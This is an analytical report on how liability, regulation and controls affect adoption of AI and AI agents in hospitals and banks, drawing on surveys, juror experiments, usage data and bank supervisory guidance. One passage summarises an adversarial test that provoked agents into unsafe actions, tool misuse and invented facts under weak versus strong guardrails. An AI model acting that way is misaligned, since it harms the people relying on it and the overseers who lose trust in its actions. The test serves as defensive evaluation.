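These studies measure different things, so their percentages don't form a league table.

| Rule change | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare pays for mammography software | Use rises from 5% to 74% in seven years | No comparison group |
| NYSE automates its quotes | About 50% more messages in active stocks | Messages are not trades |
| States restrict disclosure of patient data | 24% less adoption of electronic records | Depends on the instruments |
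| States open electronic records to lawsuits | One third less adoption | Many rules came late in the period |
| Suppliers of implant materials face lawsuits | 36% fewer implant patents | Does not measure use |
| States cap malpractice damages | 14% fewer instrument patents | Does not measure use |
| FDA publishes guidelines for a device | Faster approval | Does not measure use |

Electronic records allow a fairer comparison, because researchers have estimated the effects of both payment and legal exposure on the same technology. Before the HITECH payments, hospital adoption grew by 3.2 percentage points a year. A rule that cut this growth by a third would have removed about 1 point a year, while the payments added about 8. But the reduction may be larger when adoption is faster. A one-third cut from the 14.2 points a year that hospitals reached with the payments would be almost 5 points.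 The studies also define electronic records differently, so this rough calculation only suggests that payment has the larger effect and that audit and liability rules still matter a good deal.

The evidence on hospital records mostly suggests that tighter rules slow adoption rather than reassure adopters. Rules that restricted what hospitals could do with records, or exposed them to more lawsuits, reduced use. Results were more encouraging for rules that specified what evidence a company needed, or that addressed patients' worries while the state also provided money. People who call for "mature controls" often mean all of these, but a new duty to keep evidence and a published standard for passing a test can have opposite effects on adoption.

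The effect of liability also depends on whether a technology protects its users from lawsuits or exposes them. Doctors facing costly lawsuits seem to have bought devices that made a suit less likely, while hospitals avoided records that could help the other side. An AI agent that logs every step could do either, because the log would help a hospital if its staff had followed the agent's correct advice and the patient's lawyer if they had ignored it.

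## Experiments with managers, clinicians and mock jurors

States choose their own laws, which weakens comparisons between them. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning rules at random. Researchers can't randomly assign a liability law to hospitals, so they usually describe a rule to people and ask what they would do. The answers can show the direction of a rule's effect on people's decisions, and sometimes the reason for it. They can't show how many years the rule would delay a whole sector, because the managers in these studies don't spend money and the jurors don't decide real cases.

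### Telling managers about the law

*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) reports an August 2019 survey of American managers in health care, retail and transport. The analysis covers 1,245 of the 2,610 responses, excluding those from non-managers, people at firms with fewer than 50 employees, and people who rushed or did not pay full attention.

All the managers read that early adopters of AI were profiting from it. The control group then read about transparency, bias and safety, with no mention of law, while the other groups each read about one of four kinds of regulation. The managers then said how many business processes they would adopt AI for in the following year, from none to ten or more, and the average was 3.4.

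| What the managers read about | Change in number of processes | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| A proposed general law on AI, the Algorithmic Accountability Act | −0.55 | −16% |
| Their own industry's regulator | −0.39 (not significant) | −11% |
| Existing liability, labour and civil rights law | −0.62 | −18% |
| California's data privacy law | −0.44 | −13% |

The result for existing law is the most interesting because those managers learned of no new rule. Lee and colleagues think the reminder made them worry about how courts would apply old laws to AI. But managers who had forgotten about lawsuits, and now expected to bear more of the losses, would have answered the same way. Clearer law would help if the managers were unsure how courts would rule, but not necessarily if they just expected larger losses. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no group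 read that the law had been settled.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that industry-specific rules deter adoption less than a general law. The evidence for this is weak across the whole sample, because the −0.39 has a margin of error of about half a process either way. The industry messages also differed a lot. Transport managers read that their regulator wanted to remove barriers, while health care managers read that the FDA would examine AI products before sale. Among health care managers, the general law cut planned adoption by about 16% and the FDA message by only 3%. With only about 530 health care managers across five groups, that difference could also be chance, but it fits Stern's finding that companies cope better when they know what the FDA wants.

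Reading about regulation changed how managers would divide their AI budgets but did not significantly change how much they would spend. Reading about the general law raised the share for AI strategy by 3 percentage points, from an average of about 15%, and seems to have cut the share for training employees by about 2 points. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the study, counts work on ethical issues as part of this strategy spending. All four messages also made managers rate safety as more important. Some managers may therefore have meant to prepare first and adopt AI later, but a single survey can't show whether they would have caught up.

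The fall in planned adoption came mainly from firms with revenue below $10 million. Large banks and hospital groups make a much larger share of a sector's decisions, so the effect on diffusion could be smaller than the table suggests. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* acknowledges that the study measured intentions, not behaviour.

Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) showed 2,000 American and British managers videos about AI. Evidence that AI displaces workers lowered the managers' intended adoption and advocacy of AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. In the 2019 experiment, the reminder of existing law lowered intended adoption by about 0.2 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the two studies asked different questions, but reluctance to replace staff may matter at least as much as fear of lawsuits.

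### Doctors who overrule the machine

Some legal scholars expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because courts have traditionally compared a doctor's treatment with standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults, of whom 1,356 passed the study's checks.

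Each participant read one version of a story about a patient with ovarian cancer. In each version, an AI system recommends either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as large, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

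Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries.

| Dose the doctor gave | Did the AI recommend it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat | German adults | German physicians |
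|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

In 2020, a doctor's rating rose by 1.22 points when the dose matched the AI's recommendation, whichever dose that was, and by only 0.68 when the doctor gave the standard dose. Participants therefore judged a doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice more harshly than one who followed its advice to give five times as much.

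Tacconelli and colleagues found the same pattern among US adults and take this as evidence that such judgments are stable over time. However, the AI's agreement added only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. They had also reworded the question and told participants to imagine themselves as jurors in a lawsuit, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Americans had become less impressed by AI.

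### Would a radiologist be safer without AI?

The hospital already used the AI system in both experiments, so neither shows whether a doctor would be safer without one. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues included a group with no AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, in one case a bleed in a stroke patient's brain.

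When the story involved no AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. When the AI had missed the bleed too, 50% did, and when the AI had found the bleed but the radiologist had not, almost 75% did. Telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong lowered the share siding with the patient from 50% to a third when both had missed the bleed.

As a rough calculation from these percentages, if the AI had found a share q of the bleeds that a radiologist missed, the patient would win about 50 + 25q percent of the time, compared with 56% without AI. The AI would therefore make the radiologist more likely to lose a lawsuit over a missed bleed once q passed about a quarter. The threshold could well be lower, because with about 260 people in each group, the gap between 56% and 50% may be due to chance. But a good AI system would reduce the number of missed bleeds, so a radiologist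 might face fewer lawsuits overall.

Liability could therefore discourage clinicians from adopting AI but encourage them to agree with it once their hospital has it. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, makes the second point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, adding that the radiologist's caution then means extra tests and anxiety for patients. A manufacturer that accepts liability, as the maker of the autonomous eye exam does, spares the clinician this choice.

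Radiologists seem to defer more to AI as they gain experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. The study was not a randomised experiment, and growing trust in the AI could explain the change just as well as fear of lawsuits. If fear is part of the reason, liability law may be turning human sign-off into a formality.

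A change in procedure might reduce this pressure. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* tested one such change in a follow-up experiment with 282 people. In the case they judged, the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly dismissed it. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. The sample is small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percentage points.

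The second reading takes time, and in this story it protected only the radiologist, since the patient suffered the same harm either way. A control can help a hospital answer for a decision without improving the decision. The result also fits law professor Sara Gerke's advice, quoted in Medical Economics (2025), that for now AI is safest as a way to confirm a doctor's own judgment.

Unlike participants in these studies, real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, but settlements depend on what the parties expect a jury to decide, so participants' opinions could matter in those cases too.

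### A small right to adjust

People often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for a way to reduce this aversion. In their first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, for a bonus of up to $5. Most could choose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. If they chose the model, some had to use its forecasts unchanged, some could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and some could overrule 10 of the 20.

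People were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could adjust it, and their forecasts were better as a result. In a second experiment, how much they were allowed to adjust it made little difference. In a third, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied and more likely to choose an algorithm again.

Letting people adjust the forecasts probably helped because it got them to rely on the model at all, not because their adjustments were improvements. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often made an algorithm's forecasts worse by changing them. If loan officers and doctors react similarly, a limited right to override a machine could speed up adoption even where it prevents few errors. But the participants were mostly young people in a university laboratory, with $5 at stake and no supervisor to answer to.

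In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran a lending experiment with real money. They worked with a company that sells machine-generated credit scores and gave a random half of its lenders a slider for adjusting the scores. Sutherland (2021) reports in *Technology is changing lending* that late payments fell more and sales orders were larger after lenders used the slider to depart from the recommended amount of credit. Unlike many forecasters in the earlier research, these lenders seem to have had useful information that the model lacked.

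But all the lenders in the slider experiment already relied on the scores, so the experiment measured how much human judgment adds to a machine. It did not test whether the right to override attracts new users. Dietvorst and colleagues measured willingness to use an algorithm, but not among firms. Neither experiment shows that a bank will adopt a model sooner if its staff can overrule it.

Full automation can also raise profits. A presentation of *Rise of the Machines* describes a large American car lender that bought loans from more than 4,000 dealerships and randomly split applications equally between a new automated system and human underwriters. The published study by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) reports 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates on the system's loans. People and the system did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, so the system's advantage came from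 the harder ones. This is consistent with the slider experiment, because a system can outperform people working alone and still improve when people correct it.

ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. *The value of Man in AI and Man* reports that a Chinese small-business lender let AI decide alone from 2021 until mid-2023, then returned the decision to loan officers, who now work with AI. This is one firm's history rather than an experiment, but it shows that a firm can reduce an AI's autonomy after granting it.

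### Stronger models or better safeguards?

None of these experiments varied both the machine's capability and the controls around it. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) varied both for AI agents in health care and finance. It tested three models in two operating contexts in each sector, for a total of twelve combinations. The weak model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the middle one was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and the strong one was Llama 4 Maverick.

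Agents in the poor context had weak instructions, loosely specified tools and few guardrails. Agents in the full context had better instructions and reference material, stricter tools, more guardrails and fuller governance records. Over 10,000 conversational turns, a testing program tried to provoke errors such as unsafe actions, misuse of tools and invented facts.

| Model | Turns with a defect, poor context | Turns with a defect, full context | Share of defects removed |
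|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 98.4% | 52.1% | 47% |
| Middle | 49.8% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Strong | 49.0% | 0.8% | 98% |

Results in the two sectors were almost identical. In the simple inequality for when automation is worthwhile, controls catch a fixed share of errors, so a firm can use them in place of a better machine. Here, the better context removed about half of the weak model's defects and nearly all of the other models' defects, so safeguards and capability worked as complements. A firm with the weak model needed both a better model and better safeguards, while a firm with the middle model needed only better safeguards.

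The experiment measures readiness, not adoption, because no bank or hospital decided whether to deploy anything. The defect rates come from deliberate traps and don't predict failures in ordinary use. The full context combines controls with clearer instructions and better information, which may themselves make an agent more capable. The middle and strong models performed almost equally, so the results give little evidence of what a far better model would do without safeguards. All three models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

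Bousetouane, who works for the company behind the testing program, also proposes a readiness index. It is the geometric mean of four scores out of 100, for behaviour in tests, quality of context, evidence of compliance, and governance. The index is capped if the agent has a disqualifying fault. The weak health care agent in the full context scored 52, 92, 92 and 93, which gives an index of about 80. The agent still failed a separate exam of new traps.

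Bousetouane reports that a combination that passed the exam had a higher index than one that failed in 98% of comparisons, counting a tie as half, but a higher behaviour score in only 80%. The paper's scores contradict the 80% figure. All four combinations that passed had behaviour scores of at least 96, and all eight that failed had scores of about 52 or less, so the behaviour score alone perfectly separates passes from failures. Those scores already reflect the safeguards each agent had during testing, so safeguards still mattered, but the compliance and governance scores added nothing to the prediction beyond the behaviour score.

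## Surveys and usage data on AI agents in finance and health care

In October 2026, 80% of the firms that completed a detailed official survey of UK finance had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement.

### Finance compared with other industries

Deloitte surveyed business and technology leaders in August and September 2025, including 573 in finance. Its *State of AI in the Financial Services Industry* (2026) reports the finance results, which we can compare with those for all industries.

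| | Financial services | All industries |
|---|---|---|
| At least moderate use of agents | 21% | 23% |
| Expect at least moderate use within about two years | 71% | 74% |
| Mature governance of agents | 23% | 21% |

Finance is two points behind other industries, and with 573 respondents, chance alone could produce a gap of that size. If regulated firms had to wait for mature controls, the gap should be much larger. Life sciences and health care, which is also heavily regulated, ranks above finance, and only energy, resources and industrials ranks below it.

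The small gap between sectors is weaker evidence about firms' own controls. Mature governance was just as rare in other industries, so we would also see little difference between sectors if every firm were waiting for its own governance to mature. The use of agents by finance firms without mature governance is more useful evidence. Among finance firms, 29% reported no use of agents and 50% reported minimal use. Since 71% used agents to some extent and only 23% had mature governance, at least 48% used agents without it.

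The strong form could still hold if minimal use doesn't count as diffusion, because the 21% with at least moderate use could all be among the 23% with mature governance. The published percentages can't rule this out. Deloitte's interviews make it a little less likely, because leaders in some organisations had discovered AI models in production without formal oversight, but those interviews covered several industries and AI in general.

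The 71% who expect at least moderate use are describing an ambition, and other answers in the same survey are a reason to discount it. Among finance respondents, 24% had put at least 40% of their AI experiments into production, but 53% expected to reach that level within three to six months. Respondents also chose from labels such as "minimal" and "moderate", which two firms could apply differently to the same amount of use.

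### What UK financial firms let agents do

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA, included more precise questions about autonomy. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the results.

| What the firms' agents do | Share of firms |
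|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Communicate automatically with customers | 16% |
| Start and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Two percent of the 105 firms is about two firms. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the next year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

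This fits the weak form of the controls claim, since agents have spread but people keep most of the authority. However, the 2% figure may understate how much firms have delegated, because an agent that acts within predefined rules may not need approval for each action, just as a trading algorithm doesn't need approval for each order.

Financial firms already use older programs to handle most share trading and approve many loans, so the 9% does not mean that they refuse to let machines decide. A bank with a working credit scorecard may gain little by replacing it with an agent, however good the agent's controls are.

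The survey gives more evidence that use is ahead of controls. Almost all firms (94%) had AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half reported periodic reviews, so policies are evidently much easier to produce than working controls. If 80% of firms have agents and half monitor their AI, then at least roughly 30% have agents without ongoing monitoring.

The 2026 figure of 2% is a share of firms, while the 2024 survey's figure is a share of AI uses, so comparing them doesn't show whether anything has changed. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that one in 50 AI uses in 2024 involved fully autonomous decisions. If 100 firms each run 50 AI systems, and two of the firms have one autonomous agent each, the share of firms is 2% but the share of systems is 0.04%. The 2024 survey also covered all kinds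 of AI, not just agents.

The regulators caution that the results describe only the firms that took part. Nearly half of respondents did not complete the full survey, and firms with agents may have been more willing to answer questions about them.

There is much less evidence on hospitals. Deloitte groups health care with life sciences, so it counts drug companies that use agents in their laboratories together with hospitals that use them to schedule patients. Most of the medical evidence on autonomy comes from particular products, such as the eye exam that few clinics bill for and the note-taking software whose drafts a doctor signs.

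### AI use in the wider economy

Larger surveys usually ask about AI in general, which includes chatbots that only answer questions. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Regulation can't explain most of that gap, because most US businesses are not banks or hospitals.

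*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports much wider use. In its survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, 69% of firms used AI. The difference from the Census figure probably has a lot to do with which firms took part and how the question was worded.

Surveys of employees and executives both suggest that use is still limited. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. More than two thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

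The effects on profit are modest too. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, no more than before. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* describes similar results from a global survey, in which 40% of respondents reported higher profits from AI and 43% reported no change. A bank that hasn't made money from AI has a reason to adopt agents slowly, even if its controls are excellent.

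### What firms say holds them back

Firms rarely mention controls as their first obstacle. In Deloitte's survey, finance leaders named insufficient worker skills as the biggest barrier to fitting AI into existing work. Only 19% considered their organisation highly prepared in talent, compared with 32% in risk and governance. In the Cambridge survey, the main constraints were data quality, talent and old computer systems, although 69% of industry respondents ranked clearer regulatory guidance as a top priority.

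Forrester lists money as the first obstacle to deploying agents. Most companies can't justify putting agents into production for more than narrow gains in efficiency, so their projects remain pilots. But Forrester also calls risk management "the real constraint" in the same article. More than half of the enterprises in its research reported an uncontrolled spread of agents even after they had adopted a well-known US framework for managing AI risk. This failure of governance did not stop those firms from adopting agents.

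Reorganising work seems to matter as well. In Deloitte's survey, 84% of finance companies had not redesigned jobs around AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. This fits the slow-redesign explanation, though all the interviewees worked for Anthropic's customers.

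The most direct support for the controls claim comes from discussions the Bank of England held with firms in late 2025. According to RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), cautious risk departments and traditional model validation methods were slowing deployment. These firms had controls, but the controls suited an older kind of model. Deployment might speed up if firms used a validation method designed for agents or if they simply required less validation, but only the first would support the idea that immature controls are holding back deployment.

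The obstacle a firm names may also not be the one that most limits it. A bank that has nobody to build an agent will report a shortage of skills, because it has never tried to get an agent validated. If it hires engineers, validation may become the obstacle a year later. A ranking of barriers therefore partly measures how far firms have got in adopting agents.

Surveys can also record a lack of capability as a problem with controls. Suppose a bank's validators reject an agent because it mishandles one case in 50. The project team may report that governance blocked the agent, even though a more reliable one would have passed.

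### Coding as a comparison

AI developers sell the same models to software companies, banks and hospitals, so comparing these industries roughly holds the model constant while the setting changes. If agents do much more in coding than in finance or medicine, the models' general ability can't fully explain the difference.

Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) from late 2025 and early 2026, made by agents that its customers had built on Claude. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Cosmic, a software company, puts the finance and accounting share at 4.0%. Computing and mathematical jobs make up about 4% of US employment, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), so coding is heavily over-represented among the calls.

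Counting tool calls exaggerates the difference, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a coding agent may edit and test the same file many times. If a coding task took 50 calls and a finance task took five (hypothetical numbers), shares of 50% and 4% would mean four finance tasks for every five coding tasks.

Anthropic also had Claude rate the autonomy of each action from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7. The gap doesn't show that medicine has tighter controls than finance, because fetching a record on request needs little independence and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

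Of all the sampled calls, 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes misclassified calls as involving a human. Since about half the calls were for software, these averages are weak evidence of how closely people supervise agents in banks or hospitals.

The comparison with coding has a more basic weakness. A programmer can run an agent's code to see whether it works, and restore the old version if it doesn't. Checking a diagnosis or a legal argument may take as much expertise as producing it, and nobody can undo a wrong operation. A firm would therefore give a coding agent more freedom than a medical one even if the law treated them identically. The same model may also be better at coding.

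Coding shows how autonomy can grow without a change in the rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the settings. New users let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have replaced approval of each step with general supervision, which a bank or hospital may not be able to do if the law requires human sign-off.

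Autonomy also varies by product. Anthropic's June 2026 report found that its Sonnet model had 0.26 points more autonomy on a five-point scale in Claude Code than in the company's chat and office products. For blog posts and articles, the median session took 13 rounds of exchange in the chat and office products and a single instruction in Claude Code. The product may not be the cause, since people who choose a coding tool may be more comfortable with delegation. But neither a stronger model nor a new rule explains a difference in autonomy between users of the same model.

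Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that OpenAI's employees produced 99.8% of their AI output with its agent, Codex, rather than with ChatGPT, compared with 63% at outside organisations. OpenAI's own use is meant to show what happens when cost, access, training and buy-in are mostly no longer obstacles. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* adds that the 10% of its business customers who use its products most are pulling further ahead of typical customers, although both have access to the same products.

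Even so, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that human attention had become the bottleneck at a company that builds the models. By August 2026, agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Catalini and colleagues' model predicts this burden of checking, which arose here at a company that has built its work around agents and has no bank supervisor to satisfy.

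In the UK survey, the most common agents were for coding and general office productivity, so being regulated clearly doesn't prevent a firm from using agents. A bank that lets an agent write software but not approve a payment has the same supervisor and access to the same models for both tasks. But payments are both more tightly regulated and harder to reverse than code, and this comparison can't separate the effects of those two differences.

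### Why the counts disagree

Firms have no shared definition of an agent, so each decides what to count. One bank may count a chatbot that looks up an account balance, while another may count only a system that plans and carries out a whole task. Forrester found that three quarters of enterprise leaders said they were adopting agents, but only a small minority had anything in meaningful production beyond what it calls "agentish" chatbots.

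The stage of adoption matters as much as the definition. In the Cambridge survey, more than half of financial firms were experimenting with agents, but only about 21% had moved beyond pilots, according to Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*. The law firm thinks most of the firms beyond pilots were probably financial technology companies with specialised products. If so, the 21% figure is weak evidence about adoption at large banks.

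Vendors also sponsor many of the surveys. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025 and found that 57% of organisations used agents for more than single-step automation. A few months earlier, Deloitte had found at least moderate use in 23%. Differences in the questions could explain much of the gap, and technical leaders probably see more agents than other managers do. But Anthropic sells the models that run agents, and Deloitte sells advice on governing them, so each has a commercial interest in how the market is portrayed.

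Usage records avoid the problem of self-reporting, but measuring use by the amount of text produced can be misleading. About 17% of active OpenAI users at outside organisations used Codex by June 2026, up from almost none in August 2025, yet Codex produced 63% of those organisations' output. On average, a Codex user therefore generated at least eight times as much text as someone who used only ChatGPT. The difference in length between a long program and a one-word loan approval could be even greater, although the approval may matter more.

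Permission to use a tool is also a poor measure of how much people rely on it. In Deloitte's finance survey, 62% of workers had approved access to AI, but only 22% of those with access, or about 14% of all workers, used it in more than 60% of their daily work.

None of these sources measures diffusion as the share of eligible decisions that machines handle. Suppose an agent prepares all 10,000 of a lender's loan files and approves 100 of them without a person. The lender could truthfully say that the agent works on all of its applications or that it decides 1% of them. Only the 1% figure is comparable with the 10% and 50% marks for share trading and mortgages.

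## Current rules and individual deployments of agents

Since April 2026, the main US guidance on how banks should check their models has left out AI agents. Banks have kept deploying agents without waiting for a new standard, which suggests that regulated firms don't wait for mature controls. However, several large banks now block or restrict the agents that customers use to access their accounts.

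### What supervisors expect of a bank's models

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on model risk. Model risk is the danger that a bank makes bad decisions by relying on a faulty or misused model. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the 2008 crisis, before which banks' models had underestimated how many investments could lose value at once.

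On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the main elements of the old one:

- Validation covers a model's design, its results and its performance over time. For a credit scorecard, reviewers might check whether about 3% of the borrowers with a predicted default risk of 3% really did default, and check again when the economy changes.
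- "Effective challenge" means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed.
- An inventory lists the models a bank uses or is developing. Managers can then see, for example, that five models depend on the same forecast of house prices.

A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If the need is urgent, the bank may use the model sooner, but should then consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. Banks should also validate models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

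Agents fit this scheme badly. A scorecard gives the same applicant the same score every time, and the bank can later check the score against whether the borrower repaid. An agent may take different steps each time it does the same task, and its vendor may change the underlying model every few months, so a validation could soon be out of date.

SR 26-2 calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" in a footnote and excludes both from its scope. Banks must still decide on suitable governance and controls themselves. If an agent collects an applicant's documents and then runs a scorecard, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the agent.

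SR 26-2 is fairly weak even for the models it covers. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

### Banks went ahead without a standard

Leaving agents out could have sped up adoption or slowed it. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group, argued that clarifying SR 11-7 would reduce barriers to AI, though it still considered the guidance an effective foundation. According to the American Banker article, applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing thoughtful deployment. If both are right, removing a control that suited agents poorly should have led to more agents.

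But a bank with no standard to meet can't be sure what an examiner will accept, so a cautious bank might have waited to deploy agents. According to the American Banker article, examiners will probably keep asking how banks test and challenge their agents. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, suggests that the agencies left agents out because the technology was changing too fast for a fixed framework, not because banks could do without governance.

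Nobody has published a count of US banks' agents before and after April 2026 that would show which effect was larger, but banks did not stop deploying them. In 2025, while SR 11-7 was still in force, BNY said it had dozens of AI "digital employees", with their own logins and human managers, working on tasks such as coding and checking payment instructions. In November 2026, seven months after SR 26-2, the OCC (2026) observed that banks "continue to deploy" AI in uses that nobody had previously contemplated.

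This is good evidence that the lack of a validation standard does not prevent all use of agents. It is weaker evidence about consequential decisions, because a bank may let an agent check a payment instruction long before it lets one approve a loan. BNY's use of human managers also suggests that the bank built its own controls.

### Supervisors try to catch up

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they planned to ask banks and others for information about AI agents "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Almost three months later, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

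By June, bank examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations (PYMNTS, 2026, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*). In September, the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them small. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators have also asked banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

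On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its examiners that covers agents. It calls AI "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, but it applies to ordinary AI systems. Its main idea is that controls should depend on how much harm a failure could do rather than how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

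Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A human "in the loop" approves an action before the agent takes it, while a human "on the loop" watches the agent and can intervene. A bank might require approval for large payments, which are hard to reverse, and only monitor small ones. It might also record in advance which data an agent may use, which actions it may take and when someone should suspend it.

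The framework sets no enforceable standards, so it lacks the binding limits and validation duty that would count as mature controls. However, banks can use it to anticipate what examiners are likely to ask. In Stern's research on medical devices, published guidelines of this kind were associated with faster approvals, so the framework might speed up adoption without being binding, though it is too recent for anyone to know.

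Politicians disagree about whether banks need more rules. In September, a coalition of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts this request with the federal agencies' decision to leave agents out of their guidance. The contrast is inexact, because a law on how companies develop AI might do little to specify how a bank should validate an agent. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has made a request closer to bank supervision, asking regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

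### Customers' agents at the bank's door

The clearest case of a missing control stopping an agent involves AI assistants that customers, rather than banks, choose. A customer gives the assistant their bank username and password, and it logs in as the customer. Most banks' terms forbid this.

Mills (2026), in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts*, reports that Morgan Stanley has begun to block unvetted agents, and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, adds Wells Fargo to the list. Most banks allow or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent look at a balance but not move money. Budgeting apps such as Quicken have long had similar access.

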